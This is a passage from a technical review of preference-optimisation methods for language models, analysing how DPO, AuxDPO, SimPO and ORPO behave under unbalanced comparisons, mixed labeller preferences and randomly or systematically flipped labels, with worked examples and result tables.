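| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO: 5 of A–B, 5 of B–C, 50 of A–C | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO: 10 of each | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

In the unbalanced case, the best response becomes the least likely and the mean reward falls below its starting value. The labels contain only the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, and the calculation uses exact preference probabilities, so neither mislabelling nor a small sample explains the result. With five comparisons each of A–B and B–C, the DPO solution changes sign when the number of A–C comparisons passes 18, or about 65% of the total.

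Changing $\beta$ would not prevent the reversal, because the data determine only the product $\beta\theta$, which is 0.40 in the unbalanced case. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy move less, but in the same direction. The published probabilities fit $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, $\theta$ would be 4, and the policy would choose A 98% of the time and B 0.03%.

Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would avoid this loss of reward, at least if the optimiser works perfectly. The starting policy is always available and has a KL penalty of zero, so no policy with a lower mean reward can be optimal. DPO and reinforcement learning are guaranteed to share an optimum only when the policy is unrestricted.

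### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. Unrestricted offsets could fit every label without any change in the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the policy produced by reinforcement learning, as long as that policy stays close to the reference model.

In the three-response example, this condition requires A and B to have the same offset. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = -0.5$, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model then fits every preference probability exactly, so the comparison counts no longer matter.

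The value $\theta = -0.5$ relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective is close to $\theta = -1$, with a mean reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction, but only about halfway to this optimum.

For a dataset of $n$ pairs, write $m_i$ for DPO's implicit reward margin on pair $i$, and $g$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability under the reference model. The loss is

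$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(m_i + \delta_w^{(i)} - \delta_l^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\big(\delta_w^{(i)} g_w^{(i)} + \delta_l^{(i)} g_l^{(i)}\big)\right\|^2.$$

The second term penalises offsets that violate the restriction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks: RewardBench v2, a collection of preference data, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that they converted into pairs. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used to test it. AuxDPO improved the ordering of the test pairs more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, did better than AuxDPO in one of the twelve.

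The most useful test used answers that the models generated themselves. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. However, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with about 29 GiB for DPO.

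These results show that AuxDPO can help, but they are weaker evidence that it helps by correcting misspecification. None of the language-model tests varied how often different kinds of pairs appeared. Gopalan and colleagues did vary the number of trainable parameters, and report a clear advantage for AuxDPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. The theory predicts this, because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards.

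Yet the exact restriction makes little sense for full fine-tuning. It requires a weighted sum of $2n$ gradients to be zero, but when a model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, those gradients will generally be linearly independent, so every offset must be zero. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the restriction as a soft penalty within each batch and add a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Such offsets can also compensate for pairs that are hard to fit with the policy alone, which might improve training for reasons unrelated to the theory.

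### From three responses to a language model

Most preference datasets contain each pair of responses only once, so nearly all the counts $n_{ij}$ in the formula are 0 or 1. The example with 50 comparisons of the same pair is relevant to such data only if similar pairs affect the same parameters. If half of a dataset contrasts detailed answers with careless ones, those pairs may together determine how the model treats detail elsewhere. The proportion of each kind of comparison would then play the role that $n_{ij}$ has in the theory.

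A large model may also have enough parameters to fit nearly every training pair, even though it cannot express an arbitrary reward over all possible responses. The result on those pairs then depends less on a compromise between them and more on the learning rate, the number of training steps and how the model generalises. The theory assumes exact optimisation and unlimited labels, whereas developers usually stop after one or a few passes through a finite dataset. The example therefore proves that a reversal is possible, but it does not show how often one occurs in language models or how unbalanced a dataset must be to cause it.

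### Several kinds of user

The same dependence can arise with an unrestricted policy when the labellers disagree. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that each type of user has its own reward function and follows the Bradley-Terry model. The labels do not record the user's type. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model itself, so no single reward can match all the preference probabilities.

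In one of their examples, two equally common types of user, P and Q, judge three responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type P | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type Q | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Across both types, A beats B in 49.8% of comparisons, B beats C in 52.0% and A beats C in 57.5%. A single Bradley-Terry reward that matched the first two figures would give 51.8% for the third.

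Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their normalised Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers a response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, for each response, the average preference probability implied by the policy must equal the Borda count. This average rises with the response's implicit reward, so the reward and the Borda count give the same ranking. The Borda count, and therefore the ranking, depends on which alternatives the dataset contains.

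When A and B appear equally often, raising C's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes DPO's preferred response from B to A. Nobody ranks C first, but A beats it more often than B does. More data would not prevent the change, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

The change is small, since A and B are almost tied. At a 2% share for C, their Borda counts are 50.05% and 50.14%, and they cross when the share reaches about 3.7%. The difference from the average reward is more serious. If all three responses appear equally often, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is uniform, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of about 37%, 34% and 29%. The policy that maximises the average reward with the same KL penalty gives them 31%, 51% and 19%. DPO stays close to the reference model because the strong preferences of the two types largely cancel in the labels. Type Q's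 6-point lead for B over A becomes a 99.8% preference, and type P's 5-point lead for A becomes a 99.3% preference, so most of the difference in strength disappears.

The labellers' consistency matters too. With equal sampling, Shirali and colleagues halve every reward difference inside the logistic function, which makes the labels more random. DPO then prefers B instead of A, even though neither type's preference order has changed.

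To check whether such cases occur outside invented examples, they estimated rewards for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appears as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, it was enough to start from equal sampling and move less than 23% of the sampling probability between options (a total variation distance below 0.23). These calculations used only survey answers and involved no language model. They show that real disagreements can make a ranking sensitive to sampling, although about 80% of the rankings could not change in this way.

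Whether the Borda order is a mistake depends on the goal. Shirali and colleagues aim for the average reward, which gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones and requires measuring different people's rewards on a common scale. A developer who wants every vote to count equally might accept a Borda count, though probably not one that depends on how often a third response appeared.

A developer cannot in general tell from anonymous labels which response has the highest average reward, whatever loss they use. The proof starts with any population of users and adds people who are indifferent between all responses, while multiplying the original users' rewards so that the average stays the same. As the share of indifferent people grows, the labels approach coin flips, but the ranking by average reward does not change. Populations with opposite rankings can therefore produce almost identical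 data.

Information about who labelled each pair helps. If every type of user labels each pair, a modified DPO loss can recover the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind with the same guarantee must discard the pairs on which types disagree. They tried the modified loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels, but the experiment did not vary how often each response appeared.

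### A lower loss with a lower win rate

The distribution of comparisons also limits what we can infer about the trained model from its training loss. The DPO loss is computed on responses in the dataset, but a win rate is measured on responses the model writes. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use this difference to construct cases where the loss improves but the win rate falls.

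In their simplest case, A is better than B and both are far better than C, but the training data contain only A and B. A policy can increase the probability of A relative to B while moving most of its total probability to C. An invented set of numbers shows the size of the effect. Let A beat B 80% of the time and B beat C 95% of the time, and let $\beta = 1$:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model |
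|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 50% |
| After | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 8% |

The loss improves because A is now four times as probable as B, up from about 1.5 times. The loss has no term for C, so if training did produce this policy, the damage would not show up in the loss. The example does not show that training would produce it.

Fresh samples from the current policy would expose the problem with C, but Zhang and Ranganath show that even with such samples, a policy with a lower loss can have a lower win rate. In another of their examples, the loss uses responses from the current policy and exact preference probabilities. One policy has a loss of 0.59 and a win rate of 69%, while another has a higher loss of 0.64 but a win rate just above 70%. The first policy is also slightly further from the starting model, so a smaller KL divergence does not explain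 its lower loss. The mismatch remains because the DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict preferences, not how often the model's responses win. However, the gap in win rate is only about one point, much less than in the example with offline data.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss. In theory, methods that optimise win rate directly avoid the mismatch between the two, but they can still produce a worse model if the optimiser fails. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using the same preference scorer for training and evaluation. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one run finished with a win rate of only 42% against its starting model.

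### Whether the results apply to SimPO and ORPO

If SimPO and ORPO were the same objective in different notation, a result for one would also hold for the other. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, presents Opal, an algorithm that rewrites preference losses in a standard form, and reports that SimPO and ORPO share a form that differs from DPO's. Two losses are equivalent in this sense when they produce the same preference order and agree on which response in each pair scores higher.

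The claim about order is correct for ORPO as Hong and colleagues define it. Gaikwad, however, describes ORPO using the probability of the whole response, without correcting for length, so even the order can differ under that definition.

The SimPO and ORPO losses are not interchangeable, even though they order the two responses in a pair the same way. Suppose the typical per-token probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 in one pair, and 0.3 and 0.1 in another. SimPO compares ratios of probabilities, which are 2 and 3, so its margin is larger for the second pair. ORPO compares ratios of odds, which are 6 and about 3.9, so its margin is larger for the first. So no increasing function can convert one method's margins into the other's. This comparison also leaves out ORPO's fine-tuning term, which is not a margin between two responses.

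Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent objectives can have different gradients and lead to different trained models. The classification groups DPO with cDPO and rDPO, two losses that correct for noisy labels. Being in the same group therefore doesn't show that two methods respond alike to a change in the data.

The limit on anonymous labels also applies to SimPO and ORPO, because it concerns the information in the data and not the loss. The dependence on comparison counts carries over too, but in a different form for each method. Neither Gopalan and colleagues nor Shirali and colleagues trained models with SimPO or ORPO, but the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0 is easy to repeat with their losses if each response is a single token. With ten comparisons of each pair, both methods move the policy in the right direction. With five A–B and five B–C comparisons, SimPO, like DPO, moves it in the wrong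 direction when there are more than 18 A–C comparisons, whatever the target margin $\gamma$. ORPO starts to do so at about ten, with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.25. Its fine-tuning term raises the probability of A every time A is the chosen response, and A is chosen often because it appears in many comparisons with C.

SimPO's target margin can also make the trained policy depend on the comparison counts when DPO's would not. If $\gamma = 1$, the policy is unrestricted and the labels follow a single Bradley-Terry reward, the SimPO loss for a pair whose true rewards differ by 1 is lowest when the scaled difference in average log-probability is about 1.65. For a pair whose rewards differ by 2, the best value is about 2.88. With three responses whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the two smaller differences add up to 3.30 rather than 2.88, so the policy cannot reach the best value for every pair. The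 result is again a compromise that depends on the counts, even though DPO could fit the same data exactly.

SimPO and ORPO behave differently in the counterexample with the missing response C. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss falls from 1.01 to 0.88 as the win rate collapses, so the falling loss is misleading, as it is with DPO. The ORPO loss rises sharply because its fine-tuning term penalises the drop in the probability of A and B. This term makes ORPO more sensitive to unbalanced counts, but it also protects against probability moving to responses outside the data.

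## Experiments with wrong preference labels

The example with three responses showed that a policy can go wrong even when every label is right. To study the separate problem of wrong labels, researchers swap the labels on a known share of the training pairs, leave the test labels unchanged, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels.

In these experiments, "clean" data means data with no added errors, though it may already contain some. If 10% of the original labels were wrong and a researcher flipped a random 20% of all labels, 26% would then be wrong rather than 30%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

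The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are swapped as well as how many. Random flips give every pair the same chance of a swap, whereas response-dependent flips make that chance depend on some feature of the responses. For example, a researcher might swap mainly those pairs in which the longer response won, so that the corrupted labels favour short answers. An adversary who knows the training method could pick the pairs whose swaps do the most damage, so a method that withstands random flips may still fail against deliberate tampering.

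### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Let $m$ again be DPO's implicit reward margin on a pair, $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ the loss on that pair, and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate. Swapping the pair's labels turns $m$ into $-m$, so the loss becomes $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It mixes the loss on the pair as labelled with the loss on the swapped pair:

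$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

Training with plain DPO repeatedly on the same pair keeps raising the margin $m$ without limit. The smoothed loss is lowest at $m = \log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 1.39 for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. At that margin, the policy's implied probability for the chosen response is 80%, so minimising the loss does not push the policy's confidence above the 80% chance that the label is correct.

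Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, starts from a different requirement. It looks for a loss $f$ whose average over random flips equals the plain loss on the correct label. A pair whose correct margin is $m$ appears with margin $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and with margin $-m$ otherwise. The requirement therefore gives two equations:

$$(1-\varepsilon) f(m) + \varepsilon f(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon) f(-m) + \varepsilon f(m) = \ell(-m).$$

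Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $f(-m)$ and leaves

$$f(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For a margin of 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.2, the plain loss is 0.403, the smoothed loss is 0.543 and the corrected loss is 0.170. Smoothing adds a penalty for a large margin to the plain loss, while the correction subtracts one.

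The table compares a correctly labelled pair, whose margin is 0.7, to a pair with swapped labels, whose margin is −0.7. The push is how strongly the loss raises the margin computed from the given labels. The last column gives the average push when 80% of pairs are labelled correctly and 20% are swapped, counting the pushes from swapped pairs as negative.

| Loss | Value, correct label | Value, swapped label | Push, correct label | Push, swapped label | Net push towards the better response |
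|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.403 | 1.103 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | 0.543 | 0.963 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Corrected (rDPO) | 0.170 | 1.337 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Without flips, plain DPO would have a net push of 0.33. The correction restores exactly this value, while the smoothing in conservative DPO almost removes the push. This is because plain DPO on randomly flipped data already minimises the smoothed loss on average, so conservative DPO smooths the labels a second time. With a flip rate of 0.2, the two rounds of smoothing are equivalent to one round at a rate of 0.32.

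The correction also has drawbacks. The corrected loss has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. As the flip rate approaches one half, the divisor $1-2\varepsilon$ approaches zero and a few pairs can dominate a training step. The developer also has to supply the flip rate. If the true rate is 0.2, the net push in the example is 0.21 when the developer assumes 0.1 and 0.58 when the developer assumes 0.3. Overestimating the rate distorts training more than underestimating it by the same amount.

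The names do not reliably indicate the formula. Some papers use the name robust DPO for label smoothing. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the method of Chowdhury and colleagues this way. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) lists a baseline called rDPO but cites a different paper for it, one about separating length from quality. The sign of the second term shows which loss a study used, with a plus for smoothing and a minus for the unbiased correction.

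Both formulas also apply to SimPO, but the loss on the swapped pair has to be recalculated. SimPO subtracts its target margin $\gamma$ whichever response is marked as chosen, so swapping the labels does not just reverse the sign of the quantity inside the logistic function. ORPO is harder to adapt because its fine-tuning term needs correcting too. At a flip rate of 0.2, the unbiased version would multiply the fine-tuning loss on the chosen response by 1.33 and subtract 0.33 times the same loss on the rejected response. Training could then lower the total loss without limit by making the rejected response ever less probable.

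### Losses that limit the effect of contradicted labels

Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, counteracts the extra weight that plain DPO gives to pairs that contradict the policy. It replaces the ordinary average of the losses with

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}\right).$$

The gradient of this expression weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}$, so a pair with a high loss counts for less. When $\beta' = 1$, this weight is proportional to $\sigma(m_i)$. A pair with a margin of −0.7 then has half the weight of a pair with a margin of 0.7, which exactly offsets the doubled gradient it gets in plain DPO. A smaller $\beta'$ reduces the weight of contradicted pairs further, and with a very large $\beta'$ the method reduces to plain DPO. The method is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which other researchers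 use to prepare for users whose preferences differ from the training data.

Symmetric losses achieve something similar without any weights. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. The sigmoid loss $\sigma(-z)$ is an example, because $\sigma(-z) + \sigma(z) = 1$. Under random flips, the average loss on a pair is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

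With a symmetric loss, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the flips only scale the loss down and add a constant, so the best solution does not change. The developer does not need to know the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply such a loss to DPO's implicit reward in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, and call the method SymPO. They prove that common symmetric losses recover the order of the true rewards, and that a policy whose implicit rewards have this order earns a higher average reward than the reference model. Their proof assumes that the reward can be any function, so it does not cover a policy that is too limited to express the right order.

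Symmetric losses do not recover the strength of a preference. If labellers prefer one response 60% of the time, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin, just as it is for a preference of 99%. The sigmoid loss also has a very small gradient for pairs with large margins in either direction (a magnitude of 0.02 at a margin of −4, compared with 0.98 for DPO). This limits the damage from a wrong label, but a policy that strongly prefers the wrong response also learns little from a correct label.

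Nishimori and colleagues also consider one-sided errors, such as those of a labeller who makes mistakes only when the second of two listed responses is better. The order of the responses is arbitrary, so they swap positions at random and average the error rates for the two cases, weighted by how common each case is. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and the labeller makes no errors on those but errs on half of the rest, the average error rate is 10%.

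The averaging has limits. The motivating case is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's, and so mislabels every pair in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer. A symmetric loss can order a pair correctly only if most labels for similar pairs are correct, so it would reproduce this bias in full. The case also falls outside the theory, which assumes that both error rates are below one half.

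### Weighting each pair

A single flip rate is not enough to identify the wrong labels, so several newer methods use the policy's own margins to estimate how reliable each label is.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and write the probability of the recorded label as

$$w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

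With $w_i = 1$, this is ordinary DPO, and with $w_i = 0$, the pair trains the policy in the opposite direction. At $w_i = 0.5$, the probability is one half whatever the policy does, so the pair does not affect training. The method, RW-DPO, alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. A penalty on $-\log w_i$ keeps most weights at exactly 1.

To set the weights, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of margins, so that the growth of margins during training does not by itself make more labels look wrong. In the language-model experiments, a pair keeps its full weight unless its scaled margin is below −0.85. A pair with a scaled margin of −2 drops to a weight of 0.66 on the first update. No label can be reversed under the settings used in those experiments, because the weight never falls below about 0.54. A pair at that minimum is nearly discarded,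 since a weight of one half means no influence.

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho, Ahn and Yun, estimates three shares for each pair: one for the label being right, one for it being wrong, and one for the two responses being tied. It uses these shares to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed loss and a loss that favours a margin of zero. Training starts with plain DPO because margins carry little information until the policy has learned something.

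GAPO, the method of Cho, Kim and Kim, tests how fragile each pair's margin is by moving the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) instead uses measurable features of each pair to predict the chance that its label was flipped. Luo and colleagues note that FA-DPO is guaranteed to find the right answer only if its model of the flips is correct.

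Any method of this kind is limited by how much information one label carries. Suppose the true rewards are known exactly and a given label is equally likely to have been flipped or not. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward between the two responses. This probability, which is 27% for a difference of 1, is also the chance that an honest labeller picks the worse response under the Bradley-Terry model. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires differences of about $\log n$, which is 9.9 for the roughly 20,000 pairs in their experiment. With a difference that large, an honest labeller would pick the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so some flips will always be undetectable.

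### What random flips cost DPO

The most detailed measurements of plain DPO come from Luo and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random, using three seeds for each setting. They then used a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare the trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained for two passes (epochs) over the clean data. A win rate of 50% therefore means a model is as good as DPO with clean labels.

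| Method | Epochs | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| DPO | 2 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | 2 | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 2 | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 1 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| PLC-DPO | 2 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 1 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
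| RW-DPO | 2 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, plain DPO loses about 4 points of win rate for each of the first two 10-point increases in flip rate and about 7 for the third, an average of half a point of win rate per point of flip rate. This fall is far larger than the variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points for DPO. The win rate does not collapse suddenly, and a second epoch still adds 8 points at a flip rate of 30%, compared with 12 with clean labels.

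The results for the two corrections match the calculation above. Smoothing makes DPO worse at every flip rate, and the unbiased correction recovers between a third and most of the lost performance. But after one epoch, both methods are within a point of plain DPO, probably because all margins are close to zero early in training. At a margin of zero, each of the three losses has equally large gradients for correct and swapped pairs, and the losses differ only in the overall size of those gradients, so the methods can diverge only once the margins have grown.

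After two epochs of training, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO hold their win rates as the flip rate rises, but the one-epoch results make it less clear that they are robust. After one epoch, their win rates fall by 16 and 17 points as the flip rate rises to 30%, compared with 11 points for plain DPO. They also beat plain DPO by about 11 points on clean labels after one epoch, so a large part of their advantage is unrelated to the added errors.

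Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, studied the same range of flip rates with safety data. They trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, whose labels mark the safer response, and measured win rates with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Their method, CompassDPO, partly reverses the few pairs in each batch that most contradict the policy and reduces the effect of unusually high losses. The table also gives the share of responses that the safety classifier MD-Judge counted as unsafe. The supervised fine-tuned model had a win rate of 41.1%. The "gain kept" is the improvement over that figure at 30% flips, divided by the improvement with no flips.

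| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Gain kept | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 24% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 40% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 35% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 73% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 75% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Plain DPO has the smallest fall in win rate, only 2.4 points, because it had gained little from training to begin with. It keeps the smallest share of that gain, so by this measure it is the least robust method in the table. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO fall by almost 5 points each but still have much higher win rates than plain DPO at every flip rate. The small differences among the other methods are weak evidence, since plain DPO's win rate rose from 44.2% to 45.1% when the flip rate went from 0 to 10%, which suggests that random variation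 is at least a point.

The clean-label results of Liu and colleagues also show that a correction for noise can help for other reasons. On Llama-3-8B with no added flips, conservative DPO had a win rate of 59.5%, plain DPO 69.2% and robust DPO 82.1%. The same order held on two other models, though not on Pythia. Conservative and robust DPO must both have assumed a positive flip rate, because with a rate of zero they are identical to plain DPO. The original labels may contain errors that robust DPO corrected. But robust DPO also pushes margins up harder than plain DPO, which would help a model that has not yet learned enough from its data even if every label were right.

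Assuming label errors that are not there can make the estimated reward less accurate. Luo and colleagues simulated labels from a simple linear reward, so they could compare the estimated reward with the true one. With no flipped labels, the relative error was 0.16 for plain DPO and 0.45 for robust DPO, which had to choose from a list of positive flip rates and so could not assume a rate of zero. When 20% of the labels were flipped, robust DPO had the lower error, at 0.30 compared with 0.56 for plain DPO.

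### Do the weights find the wrong labels?

When researchers flip the preference labels themselves, they can check whether a method gives less weight to the flipped pairs. RW-DPO does so only weakly in a language model. At a flip rate of 20%, it lowered the weight of 15% of the pairs, and 40% of those were flipped. It lowered the weight of 31% of all flipped pairs and 11% of the unflipped ones. In the linear simulations, where only pairs with a large difference in reward were flipped, it lowered the weight of 95% of the flipped pairs and under 1% of the unflipped ones. The simulated reward had the form that the method assumes, which cannot be expected of a language model's margins.

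GAPO's weights behave similarly. When 20% of the preference labels were flipped at random, flipped pairs received 17% less weight on average than unflipped ones by the end of the first epoch. Flipped pairs made up 30% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 17% of the fifth with the highest. Cho, Kim and Kim warn against using the weights to classify labels as right or wrong.

The evidence on whether PLC-DPO identifies flipped pairs is mixed. Cho, Ahn and Yun report that with 20% corruption, a flipped pair ranked above an unflipped one on the method's "wrong label" score about 73% of the time. But Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO applied the same amount of reversal to flipped and unflipped pairs. It still matched RW-DPO's win rate, so it can evidently perform well without directing its corrections at the flipped pairs. Both findings could be accurate, because the first concerns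 the order of the scores and the second concerns the size of the correction.

Judging the methods by their accuracy on held-out pairs would have led to the wrong conclusion about which ones work. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, as the flip rate increased from 0 to 30%, plain DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs after one epoch rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.9%, while its win rate fell by 11 points. After two epochs at 30% flips, conservative DPO had the highest accuracy of all the methods (66.9%) but the lowest win rate. RW-DPO had the highest win rate, although its accuracy was among the lowest (61.2%).

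### SimPO and ORPO

None of these five papers compares DPO, SimPO and ORPO on the same corrupted data, so their results cannot show which of the three is most robust to wrong labels. The corrections are designed for DPO, and in most of the experiments DPO is the only uncorrected method.

SimPO appears in one comparison. Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random and tested it on AlpacaEval 2:

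| Method | Length-controlled win rate, no flips | 20% flips | Raw win rate, no flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 25.1 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 27.8 | 38.7 | 29.9 |
| Dr. DPO | – | 27.4 | – | 23.3 |

SimPO's score fell by 7 points with the correction for length and by 10 without it. The starting model's length-controlled score was 17.1, so SimPO kept 53% of its gain over that model. In separate runs with clean labels, SimPO's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds, so a fall of 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. GAPO, which uses the same length-normalised log-probabilities as SimPO, lost slightly more on the length-controlled measure and kept a similar share of its gain, 58%. It still scored 2.7 points higher than SimPO on the corrupted data, but this lead comes from one run of each method and could be due to chance.

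Comparing these figures with those for DPO would not show which loss is more robust. DPO lost 8 points at the same flip rate in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, but that experiment used a smaller model, a different judge and a different opponent. Cho, Kim and Kim report scores for DPO and ORPO on the same Mistral model after training on clean labels, but not after training on the flipped data.

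Safety data would be a demanding test for ORPO because of its fine-tuning term. If 20% of the labels were flipped, one in five fine-tuning targets would be a response that the labeller wanted the model to avoid.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips leave more correct labels than wrong ones for every kind of pair, so the average gradient tends to point in the right direction but is smaller. If the flips depend on the responses, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones for one kind of pair, and the policy can learn a false rule from them.

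Cho, Kim and Kim compared the two on the same model. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, once with random flips and once with flips selected by length so that the labels favoured shorter responses. The table gives reward accuracy on the test set:

| Method | Type of flip | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
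| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

With 10% of the labels flipped, plain DPO loses 1 point of accuracy if the flips are random and nearly 12 if they depend on response length. Dr. DPO is better than plain DPO under random flips, but falls below it, and below chance, once length-dependent flips reach 20%. This may be because Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels with high losses. If the policy has learned to prefer short responses, it fits the wrong labels well, and the correct labels are the ones with high losses. The same could happen with any method that uses the policy's margins to assess labels. GAPO does better than plain DPO in the middle of the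 range, but is level with it at 40%. These results are accuracies without win rates, and accuracy can be a misleading guide to a model's writing.

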